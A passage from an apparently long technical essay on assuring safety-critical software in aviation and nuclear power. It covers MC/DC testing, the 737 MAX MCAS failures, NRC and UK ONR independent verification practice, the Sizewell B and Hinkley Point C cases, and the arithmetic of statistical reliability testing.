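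Suppose the programmer forgot the spinning wheels and wrote "A and B". Test 4 reveals the mistake, because the spoilers stay down when they should deploy. But tests 1 to 3 already give full MC/DC of the faulty code, which has only two conditions. Test 4 exists because the tester worked from the requirement. DO-178C requires testers to derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised.

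Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". The spoilers would then rise whenever the wheels were spinning, armed or not. The faulty code still passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC of it. Replacing test 2 with one where only C is true would still give a valid set of four, and would catch the fault. A supplier can therefore truthfully report complete coverage and still have missed a serious mistake that another compliant set of tests would have found.

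### The service record

Certified airborne software has a good public record. Investigators have traced few, if any, fatal airliner crashes to code that departed from its requirements. The known problems are usually subtler. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a faulty unit had sent brief, false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers filtered out such spikes, but the filter could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. In 2015 the FAA ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off the aircraft's electrical power periodically, because a software counter would overflow after 248 days of continuous running and could cut all alternating current. Laboratory tests had revealed the fault before it occurred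 in flight.

A record like this rules out high failure rates. If Level A functions failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would have 500 such failures annually, and these would have been noticed. The record cannot confirm that a particular aircraft type meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. The Australian investigators knew of no other case like the Qantas one in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. That rate is within the target for a hazardous failure but about 36 times the target for a catastrophic one, and a single event cannot show how severe the next would be.

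The record provides even less evidence about DO-178C itself. Airliners also have duplicated equipment and trained pilots, and the industry has a strong habit of reporting incidents. No comparable fleet flies with software built another way, and many aircraft carry software built to earlier editions of the standard. If a program correctly implements a dangerous requirement, an analyst may not count the resulting accident as a software failure.

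### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people between them. On both flights a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false angle of attack.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. The first version acted only in steep, high-speed turns. It needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that trims the aircraft, by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Activation then depended on the angle of attack, which MCAS read from a single sensor.

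The hazard assessment should have caught this, but Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, one step below hazardous, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong, and that it had made reliance on one sensor acceptable under the certification rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the accidents, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so the crews had to deal with several apparent emergencies. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to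 an activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the 2020 report of the US House of Representatives transportation committee.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would use trim to reverse each MCAS movement before the next one. When they did, MCAS reset and activated again five seconds later. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

The FAA could not easily question any of this, because it authorises a manufacturer's employees to approve much of a design on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had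 too few experienced engineers, and it saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA flight test staff knew about the low-speed change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

Following the software standard, DO-178C, could not have removed the main cause of the crashes. The MCAS code met its requirements, and DO-178C starts from requirements that systems engineers have already derived from the aircraft's design and hazard assessment. Perfect MC/DC of the MCAS logic would have shown that MCAS pushes the nose down at a high angle of attack, as intended.

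Tests with abnormal inputs would have helped only a little. On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty reading jumped to about 75 degrees in under a second, and a check on the size or speed of the change could have rejected it. The Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so its values were believable. Only a comparison with the aircraft's second sensor would have exposed both faults. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and lets MCAS activate only once per high angle-of-attack event.

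A stricter hazard rating would have improved safety more by changing the design than by changing the code. The certification rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic effect, so a catastrophic rating would have forced Boeing to stop relying on a single sensor, whatever the software level.

DO-178C does cover one related fault. Boeing intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the supplier's display software gave the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. DO-178C requires a check that software requirements comply with system requirements, which is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor. A working alert might have led mechanics to the bad sensor after the previous day's flight, on which MCAS also activated. Applying DO-178C properly might therefore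 have preserved a useful warning, but it would have left MCAS, the dangerous function, unchanged.

### How the NRC licenses digital protection systems

The NRC writes a few standards into law and treats many others as acceptable methods. The main standard written into law is IEEE 603, which covers the design of whole safety systems. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that applications for new plants since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition, while some older plants may still use IEEE 603's predecessor, IEEE 279. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which has a new clause on common cause failure. The clause's first sentence would legally require designers to address any common cause failure that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause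 as guidance.

Standards that IEEE 603 cites are not compulsory. If the NRC has endorsed one in a regulatory guide, an applicant can use it to meet the corresponding requirement, but must justify any other method to the staff. NRC staff then review the application and may audit the supplier's records. Under the Alternate Review Process, they can approve a change based on the design and the development plans before the supplier has finished factory testing. The plant's owner must then oversee the supplier, and the NRC can inspect the remaining work.

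*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides NRC staff's reviews, says that hidden design defects can survive development, verification and testing. Except in fairly simple designs, nobody can test a digital system fully or know all the ways it might fail. The NRC considers a common cause failure of duplicate channels too unlikely to count among the events for which a plant must be fully designed, but it still requires the applicant to analyse such a failure.

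For the pressure trip with four identical computers, the applicant assumes that all four fail just as a fault drives the pressure up. Reactor engineers then calculate how the plant would respond, using realistic values instead of the pessimistic ones normal in safety analysis. The design may pass if something else keeps the consequences acceptable, such as a separate system that trips the reactor on high temperature or an operator who has 20 minutes to press a button. Otherwise, the applicant may have to add another way of shutting the reactor down. Staff also consider failures in which the software acts when it should not.

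This method is attractive because nobody has to estimate the chance that the software fails. The applicant only has to show that the plant can survive the failure, and reactor physics is a better basis for that than a list of software techniques. But the analysis depends on the assumption that the second means of protection is independent of the first. The wrong rate limit would make a second computer fail too if its designers held the same belief about sudden jumps in pressure. The NRC asks applicants to document why the second means is unlikely to suffer the same failure. One published method scores how diverse two systems are, but nobody has benchmarked it, and the NRC warns its staff against accepting its result as the only justification.

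The NRC loosened its policy in 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, set out four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough layers of defence and enough diversity, in proportion to the system's importance to risk.
2. It analyses each assumed common cause failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach or both.
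3. It shows that each failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or "not risk significant". If a failure is risk significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, a diverse means is compulsory.
4. The control room has independent and diverse displays and controls for critical safety functions, unless another approach is equally safe.

The diverse means in the third point can be equipment outside the NRC's top category, if it is good enough to do the job, or an operator acting in time. The 2023 change was to accept risk-informed arguments, which let an applicant justify measures other than diversity.

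These arguments bring back the problem that the older method avoided. An applicant can sensibly call a failure insignificant because its consequences are small, but if the reason is that the failure is improbable, somebody has to judge how improbable. According to the NRC's own review guidance, traditional design analysis cannot predict that probability. Staff should scrutinize any case that relies mainly on a software fault being rare.

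In January 2026, the NRC (2026) approved a digital replacement for analogue safety systems at the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* quotes the NRC as calling Limerick the first operating plant authorised to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Combining functions this way can create failures that separate equipment did not have, so the analysis of common cause failures is especially important.

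### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

US reactor licensing has a second group of reviewers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), whose outside experts advise the NRC's commissioners. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* gives the committee's legal duty as advising on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. ACRS's *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) records two subcommittee reviews and one full-committee review of the change to the policy on common cause failure before the commissioners approved it.

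That role is shrinking. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum the law requires. At a 2026 meeting, the ACRS said it was prioritizing new reactors and new or revised safety standards, particularly "unique, novel, and noteworthy" issues. In July it applied the same priorities to the NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor licensing. The proposal is 553 pages long, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and the ACRS reviewed selected aspects of five topics.

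The NRC moved to write the committee's narrower role into its regulations on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule limits the committee to reviews that the NRC considers legally necessary and ends its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. It also removes the wording that allowed the NRC to refer operating licence amendments to the committee. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The commissioners can still request a particular review.

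The change to licence amendments matters most for digital systems, because an existing plant replaces its protection system through an amendment, as Limerick did. The committee will probably still review a new reactor with novel digital controls, but it may not review the next large retrofit unless the commissioners ask it to.

More of the work will then rest with NRC staff, who are losing experienced colleagues. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people. It also reports that a new rule lets applicants reuse test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. The NRC insists that it will still review each application independently. That will require staff with enough time and expertise to question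 data that another department has already accepted.

### Who checks, and what they can see

The regimes differ less in how many people check the software than in whom those people work for.

| Regime | Who checks | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Supplier's staff other than the author | All the supplier's work |
| | FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA | Submitted plans and summaries, and other records on request |
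| US reactors | A verification team separate from the designers, often within the supplier | All the supplier's work |
| | NRC staff, and sometimes the ACRS | The application, and supplier records through audits and inspections |
| UK reactors | The supplier's own verifiers | All the supplier's work |
| | A team independent of the supplier, arranged by the dutyholder | The finished system, and its source code where the dutyholder can obtain it |
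| | ONR inspectors | The safety case and its supporting evidence |

Reviewers with more access tend to have less independence. The supplier's engineers can see everything, but they share an employer, a schedule and often beliefs with the people who wrote the software. The regulator's staff are freer to object but see much less. Every DO-178C applicant must submit to the FAA a plan, a list of the software's components and versions, and a summary of what the supplier achieved. The FAA can ask for more, or it can choose not to be involved. In that case, the applicant may treat the objectives for dealing with the regulator as satisfied once it has produced the required documents.

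The UK arrangement is meant to provide both by giving outsiders the finished product and, if possible, the code. It would not necessarily have caught the fault in MCAS. An outside team that tested the software only against Boeing's requirements would have passed it, as Boeing did. To find the fault, the team would have needed the hazard assessment and the freedom to ask what else a pilot would see and hear when the sensor failed.

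## Independent confidence-building measures

Under ESS.27, the independent team can question the specification as well as the code. An outside checker would have needed that freedom to catch the fault in MCAS. The team examines the finished program that will run in the plant and reviews the design and production work, including how the supplier interpreted the specification. It also assesses the whole test programme, tracing the tests back to the requirements.

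ONR wants the team to be independent of both the supplier and the people who specified the system. The second condition is easy to overlook, because a dutyholder may well specify its own protection system. If the dutyholder's engineers chose the wrong rate limit, they should not be the ones to judge it.

An independent team may need permission to question the specification as much as it needs access to the code. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* cites informal reports that, once very reliable software has entered service, engineers trace about as many defects to the requirements as to the programming. If so, a team that takes the requirements as given is looking for only about half of these defects.

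### Why the team waits for the final version

The independent team waits until the supplier has finished all its checks, partly because evidence about one version of a program does not carry over well to the next. An engineer who finds that a beam holds 9 tonnes and 11 tonnes can assume it will hold 10, but a program that works for two inputs may fail for one between them because it operates in discrete steps. Changing one character may alter what the program does for a single input or for all of them. This discontinuity limits what anyone can infer from successful tests and makes the effect of a change much harder to predict. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) treats it as the main difference between computers and conventional equipment.

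Waiting also preserves the value of the outside team's evidence. If the team checked every draft and the supplier corrected whatever the team found, the team would in effect be joining the supplier's reviewers. A clean final result would then be weak evidence about the supplier's own process, and the team would partly be judging its own work.

The drawback is that faults cost more to correct at the end. At Darlington in Canada, the regulators decided to apply IEC 880, the forerunner of IEC 60880, when work on the two computer-based shutdown systems was well advanced. According to Welbourne, they required much extra work, including a restatement of the requirements in formal logic and an analysis of both systems' code.

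ONR therefore wants the dutyholder to plan the independent measures at the start of the project, even though the team carries them out at the end. Nuclear Engineering International reported that regulators from Canada, France, the UK and the US took a similar view, listing the extent and form of independent assessment among the matters to settle at the earliest stage. ONR also lets a dutyholder argue for starting the measures on code that has passed the manufacturer's own independent verification. That seems a fair compromise, provided someone checks that the code did not change afterwards.

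### Static analysis of the pressure trip

Suppose the trip limit is 160 bar and the program rejects any reading more than 2 bar above the last one it accepted. Call the new reading P and the last accepted reading L. Each cycle, the program does this:

1. If P − L is more than 2, use L. Otherwise use P, and store it as the new L.
2. If the value in use is more than 160, trip the reactor.

For a class 3 system, ONR's example of static analysis may be only a design review, in which people read the design and judge whether it makes sense. This could expose the rate limit if a reviewer understands pressure faults.

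Class 2 adds control flow and data flow analysis. Control flow analysis maps the orders in which instructions can run, so it finds unreachable code and loops with no exit. Data flow analysis follows each variable from where it is set to where the program uses it. Here it finds that the program uses L in the first cycle before setting it. If the memory contains zero, a first reading of 155 bar looks like a jump of 155 bar. The program rejects it, keeps the zero, and rejects every later reading for the same reason. On a test bench, the memory may still contain a sensible value from the previous run, so the trip can work in every test and still fail after a cold start.

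For class 1, analysts also check boundary values, look for run-time errors and hold formal inspections of the code. The boundaries are readings of exactly 160 bar and jumps of exactly 2 bar, where a programmer can easily write "more than" instead of "at least". A run-time error could arise if the program multiplied the sensor's raw count by 10 and stored the result as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. A count of 3,300 should give 33,000, but on many processors it would wrap round to −32,536, and the program would read a high pressure as an impossibly low one.

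A more powerful kind of analysis derives a formula for what the program does. For the two steps above, the program trips if

(P − L ≤ 2 and P > 160) or (P − L > 2 and L > 160).

If L is above 160, the program has already tripped, so only the first bracket matters before a trip. The plant needs a trip whenever P is above 160, but the program does not trip if P is also more than 2 above L. For example, with L at 159 and P at 162, the program does nothing. It keeps L at 159, so it also does nothing when the next reading is 165.

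An analyst can see the fault in one line of algebra, but only by comparing the formula with what the plant needs. The supplier's specification contains the same rate limit, so an analyst who compares the formula with the specification will find an exact match and can report a mathematical proof that the program is correct.

ONR also warns that a verification tool may report only one example of each type of error, and that this example may hide a more dangerous one. An analyst who sees a single overflow warning should therefore look for others.

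### Comparing the machine code

That analysis covers only source code, which the processor never runs. A compiler translates it into machine code, which someone then loads into the computer's memory. For a class 1 system, ONR expects checkers to translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification. They might use one tool to turn the raw numbers into readable instructions and another to turn the instructions into mathematics, then try to prove that the result is equivalent to the specification. The dutyholder can count this work as part of production excellence or as an independent measure.

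Checkers can also compare the machine code with the source code. This check is narrower but gives a clear answer. It would reveal whether the compiler had turned "more than 160" into "more than 16", a technician had loaded last month's version, or an insider had added something. The comparison is easier if the compiler rearranges the program very little, and ONR wants any such optimisation to be simple and provably correct. Neither comparison would reveal the wrong rate limit, because the compiler would have translated it faithfully.

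### Stress tests and forbidden behaviour

Independent testers should stress test the system as well as repeat the supplier's demonstration that it works. In a stress test, they load the system as heavily as they can, for example by changing every sensor reading at once or filling the communication links with messages, and measure whether the computer still finishes each cycle on time. A program that responds in a tenth of a second in normal operation but takes five seconds when many alarms arrive at once would be slowest during an accident. ONR expects evidence that the system has enough spare processor time and adequate scan times and data rates.

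In a negative test, testers try to make the system do something it must never do. They might enter a trip limit outside the permitted range, disconnect a sensor or restart one computer halfway through a trip. For the pressure trip, the most important rule is that the pressure must not stay above 160 bar for more than, say, half a second while the magnets are still on. Testers can feed in thousands of pressure histories and check this one rule every time.

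A tester can apply the rule without knowing that a rate limit exists, and the fault appears as soon as one history rises fast enough. To make sure that some histories rise that fast, the testers need the plant's fault analysis as well as the software specification.

### Different people, methods and tools

ONR wants the independent team to use different methods from the supplier and the people who specified the system, wherever reasonably practicable. It also wants the team to use a different static analysis tool from the designers. Outside people, a second method and a second tool each protect against different kinds of mistakes.

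| What differs from the supplier's checks | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| People: an outside team repeats the supplier's review | A rate limit that the supplier's engineers took for granted, or a problem they felt pressure to play down | An overflow at one sensor reading, which reviewers anywhere tend to overlook |
| Method: analysts examine code that the supplier only tested | An overflow that no test happened to trigger | A wrong requirement, if both methods treat it as the right answer |
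| Tool: analysts run a second static analyser | A fault that the first analyser missed because of its own bug | A wrong rate limit, which no analyser can recognise as wrong |

A contractor can be a separate company and still not be independent in the sense that ESS.27 requires. CORYS spent three years verifying and validating software for about 50 safety controllers for Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, with documentation running to more than 60,000 pages. But CORYS's *Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C* names Framatome, the supplier, as the client. However good the work is, it counts as production excellence rather than independent confidence-building, because the supplier chose the checker, set the schedule and paid for the work.

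Diversity of tool can be just as hard to judge. MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, a vendor's account, describes EDF using Polyspace products in both parts of the procedure. In the production excellence work, EDF checks for vulnerabilities and breaches of coding rules. In the independent work, it typically uses one Polyspace tool for class 2 and adds another, which can prove the absence of certain run-time errors, for class 1. It helps that proving and searching are different methods, but if two products from one vendor share the component that reads the source code, a bug there could make both give wrong results. A dutyholder should check this before claiming that the tools are diverse.

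People matter most, because only a person can ask whether the rate limit should exist, but they are also the hardest to assess. For a class 1 system, ONR therefore wants someone outside the independent team to justify why the team's combination of measures is rigorous enough.

### When the checks find many faults

The ideal outcome is a searching examination that finds no significant faults. If the team finds many, ONR requires the dutyholder to have them corrected, re-examine the production process to establish whether similar errors have occurred elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements.

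Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the team's methods detect a fraction d of the faults present. If it finds n faults, the number that remain is about

n × (1 − d) / d.

If d is 0.6 and the team finds 3 faults, about 2 remain. If it finds 12, about 8 remain. A supplier that corrects all 12 has a better program than before, but the high count is also evidence of more faults that nobody has found. These are likely to be the hardest to detect, and each correction may introduce a new fault.

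The type of fault matters too. If one programmer misunderstood how the sensors report a failure, the team should check everything else that programmer wrote. If nobody on the project understood it, the weakness is in the training or the requirements, and the whole program is suspect.

By the same formula, a clean result is weak evidence of good software unless d is reasonably high. The team may find nothing because the software is good or because its method can't detect faults. ONR therefore wants the dutyholder to show that each technique is adequate before the team relies on it, and to be especially thorough for new techniques. One way to do this would be to plant known faults in a copy of the program and count how many the team finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

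Neither the formula nor ONR sets a limit on the number of acceptable faults. A fixed limit would be a mistake, because 50 spelling errors in comments matter less than one sensor reading that the program silently discards. But a long series of minor discrepancies can reduce confidence, and assessors have no agreed way of deciding by how much.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B in Suffolk was the first British nuclear power station to rely on computers as its first line of protection. Westinghouse supplied the primary protection system, whose program had about 100,000 lines of code. Identical copies ran in four channels, any two of which could trip the reactor. The buyer, Nuclear Electric, had to satisfy the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor.

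In October 1991 the government told Parliament that the inspectorate would not consent to use of the software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellence of production, an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. ESS.27 still has much the same structure.

Several groups did the independent work. The nuclear engineering company NNC, Welbourne's former employer, provided reviews and expert help. Analysts applied MALPAS, a static analysis toolset, to the protection software. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, describes this analysis as retrospective, meaning that the analysts worked on existing code. He cites a method by Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric for showing that the source code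 was equivalent to the contents of the memory chips. Nuclear Electric was independent of Westinghouse, but it was also the buyer and was waiting to open the power station.

Engineers also traced the requirements through to the program and tested the system on randomly generated plant fault scenarios. Welbourne reports about 10,000 successful trips in similar tests at Darlington but gives no figure for Sizewell B. He estimates that the whole demonstration took 250 person-years, which is 400 lines of code per person-year, or less than two lines per working day. By another estimate, the buyer put about as much effort into evaluating the system as the developer put into building it.

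Experience at Sizewell B suggested that experts can be very effective at finding faults by reading code closely, although some types of fault are very hard to find that way. Different review methods also seemed to catch different types of fault. Both observations support ONR's preference for dissimilar methods.

Nuclear Electric claimed that the primary system would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. This modest figure was enough because a simple hard-wired system provided backup. The inspectorate had judged in 1991 that software could be credited with about 1 failure in 10,000 demands if it met all the inspectorate's requirements, so the claim left a tenfold margin. The assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the evidence supported the claim.

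The Independent reported that a British Computer Society task force had written an open letter to the inspectorate that called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. The task force saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification and inferred that errors might remain. It made seven detailed recommendations and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1993), the government relayed the inspectorate's view that the letter raised no safety issue that was not already being dealt with.

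Both sides could have been right, since a program can contain errors that demands rarely trigger. The argument was about how sure anyone could be. Some critics wanted many statistically representative tests, which would have supported the same claim with more confidence. The assessors had no agreed principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. ONR now highly recommends such tests, and the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* claims that the university's own research was a major factor in that decision.

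The Sizewell B assessment rightly examined the product itself in several different ways. But it took 250 person-years, which is a great deal of work to justify a claim of 1 in 1,000, and it still left informed outsiders unsure whether the program met its specification.

### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C, for British assessment with a pre-construction safety report. The revision history of one chapter, first issued in January 2008, shows that the companies added a section on software in March 2011. It covered production excellence and independent confidence-building measures, including statistical testing. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012) contains a rewritten version of that section, with more on the computer platforms, smart devices and complex programmable electronics.

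By then the companies had chosen a computer platform and a way of programming it. Engineers program the reactor protection system by connecting standard, pre-tested blocks into function diagrams on a screen, and a generator turns the diagrams into application code. The editor checks that each connection joins an output to an input of the same type and that settings fall within permitted ranges.

Automatic code generation should eliminate many coding mistakes, but the independent team still has to check the diagram for errors. For example, the editor would accept a rate limit of 2 bar, even if it were wrong, because it is a valid number in a valid block. The generator needs separate attention because the same engineering tools produce software for class 1, class 2 and class 3 systems, so one fault in it could affect all three. The supplier also validates the functions in a simulation built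 from automatically generated code, so a team that wanted independent evidence would have to examine the final code in another way.

Adopting both kinds of evidence did not resolve ONR's significant concerns about how the control systems fitted together, so the companies changed the design. They reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and added a safety system that uses no computers. They also allowed the protection system to send data to less important systems but not to receive any from them, and provided class 1 displays and manual controls. These changes probably improved safety more than another round of code analysis would have, because they limit the harm from faults that analysts miss.

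In April 2020, Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reported that the engineering company Atkins would independently assess the reactor protection software with MALPAS, and had to finish before fuel loading. Atkins expected the analysis to be the largest formal proof yet completed with the toolset. Atkins would begin with a trial analysis to demonstrate the use of MALPAS and define the methods, which is the kind of prior demonstration ONR asks for.

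### Smart instruments

A protection system also depends on small devices that were not designed for nuclear use, such as smart sensors, relays and valve positioners. The buyer can adjust a few settings but cannot change what the device does. The maker usually sells it across industry and regards the source code as a trade secret. A nuclear buyer that wants 40 sensors has little bargaining power over a maker that sells thousands to oil refineries.

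ONR applies ESS.27 to these devices too, and gives an example of how the independent measures might increase with the safety class. It says that the example is not definitive and that the industry has no agreed general approach.

| Class | Independent measures in ONR's example | If the maker withholds the source code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Type and commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on earlier use, evidence of the maker's pedigree, analysis of hardware failures | The dutyholder may still succeed with a wide range of other measures, such as extra dynamic testing |
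| 2 | The class 3 measures, plus static and dynamic analysis of the code, an independent desk review of it, and certification backed by evidence | Statistical testing may be appropriate, with a justification |
| 1 | The class 2 measures, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of the tools | The example offers no substitute |

The class 1 column in ONR's example covers only SIL 3, so a dutyholder cannot use it to justify a claim that needs SIL 4.

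Some of the class 3 measures are weak evidence about software. A good record in other plants shows that a sensor copes with ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the sensor can handle the demand that matters, a very fast pressure rise, if none of those plants ever had one. A maker's pedigree is just another form of process evidence. Engineers learn more from type tests, which put a sample device through heat, vibration and its normal functions, but they learn mainly about the hardware.

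Testing a device from the outside cannot fully replace access to its code. A tester who does not know that a sensor smooths its readings over five seconds may never try a two-second spike, whereas an analyst with the code would see the smoothing. A maker with legitimate concerns about trade secrecy could let analysts read the code on its own premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the maker refuses, a dutyholder with a class 1 function would do better to buy a simpler device than to build an elaborate case for one whose code analysts cannot read.

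Some dutyholders carry out one generic assessment of a device and reuse it in several applications. ONR accepts this in principle but wants them to record the limits of the assessment and show that the device suits each use. Reuse saves money, but it encourages dutyholders to fit the same approved sensor throughout a plant, where one hidden fault could then disable them all. The manufacturer can also change the firmware with little notice, leaving the dutyholder with an assessment of a version it can no longer buy. ONR therefore wants a strategy for upgrades and obsolescence.

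### Cost, access and routine

The cost objection is serious. In 1997 the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations found that showing software to be dependable enough at the time of licensing had often been difficult and expensive. It called for a review of how the UK nuclear industry organised independent assessment, and suggested looking at other industries, including US aviation, where company engineers act for the regulator. Since the 737 MAX crashes, delegating assessment to company engineers seems a poor way to save money.

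Some defence projects of the time used cheaper forms of independent assessment, limited to perhaps a few per cent of the development budget. Welbourne describes an approach based on US practice, in which an independent contractor reviews the supplier's work and decides whether to analyse all the code or only samples. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge the general quality of a program, but it is much less useful for finding a single line that disables the trip. If the contractor analyses a randomly chosen tenth of the code, it has a 1 in 10 chance of including that line.

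Pressure to cut costs has returned. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) blamed complex and bureaucratic regulation for huge delays and rising costs, often for little benefit. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is adopting all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. The taskforce reviewed nuclear regulation in general, but software assessment is an obvious candidate for savings. The best place to start is probably work that repeats what the supplier has already done well. A week with a process engineer who questions the pressure requirements costs little in comparison and addresses the kind of mistake the other checks are least likely to catch.

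Access also affects the cost. A dutyholder that negotiates access to source code, design records and programmers before signing the contract can include it in the price. If it asks afterwards, the supplier can refuse or charge what it likes. Without access, the independent team has to reconstruct what the supplier could have explained quickly.

A less visible risk is that the checks become routine. Analysts have used MALPAS at Sizewell B, at Temelín in the Czech Republic and now for Hinkley Point C, and in 2020 Atkins said it had exclusive rights to use the toolset. Experience with one tool is valuable, but a supplier who knows which tool will be used can aim to pass its checks. If the supplier runs the same analysis first and corrects whatever it reports, the program will be somewhat better, but the independent run will find nothing. The clean result in the safety case will then add very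 little to what the supplier already knew. ONR's example tables could have a similar effect if dutyholders copied them as checklists, although ONR requires a justification for each set of measures.

The independent team may also become too comfortable with its client. It is independent of the supplier, but the dutyholder normally hires it, and the dutyholder wants the plant to open. Much of the work relies on expert judgement, so a specialist firm that hopes for the next contract may be more inclined to call a doubtful finding minor. ONR requires the safety case to report the team's findings and how the dutyholder resolved them, which an inspector can check. An inspector could also ask when the team last found something important, and what it did differently from its previous project.

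## Statistical testing: how many tests a reliability claim needs

Statistical testing measures the software's reliability numerically, whereas most independent checks end in somebody's judgement of how good the software is. Testers choose demands at random, in the proportions in which the plant would produce them, run the finished system on each one and count the failures. If there are none, they can calculate how high the probability of failure on demand (pfd) could still be. The calculation is short, but making sure that it applies takes most of the work.

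### The rule for failure-free tests

Suppose the pressure trip fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n such tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the trip would pass ten tests in a row 99.9 per cent of the time, so ten passes are very little evidence that p is smaller than that. It would pass 46,050 in a row only 1 per cent of the time, so that many passes give testers good reason to think p is smaller.

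To claim a pfd of p with confidence C, the testers need the chance of a lucky clean run to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence, this is −4.60517 / −0.000100005, or 46,050 tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives a rule of thumb for any claim.

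| Confidence | Failure-free tests for a pfd of 1 in 10,000 | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,932 | 0.7 / p |
| 95% | 29,956 | 3 / p |
| 99% | 46,050 | 4.6 / p |

ONR rounds the first and last of these to 7,000 and 46,000. The lower figure is enough only for the plant's risk model. A claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests, but moving from 95 to 99 per cent confidence increases the number by only about half.

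"99 per cent confidence" means that if a program's pfd were 1 in 10,000 or worse, at least 99 out of 100 such test campaigns would produce a failure. This is different from a 99 per cent chance that the pfd is better than 1 in 10,000. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the program, perhaps based on how the supplier built it.

The wrong rate limit makes the trip fail on 1 demand in 100. By the same formula, 459 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of exposing this fault, even if nobody suspects the rate limit beforehand.

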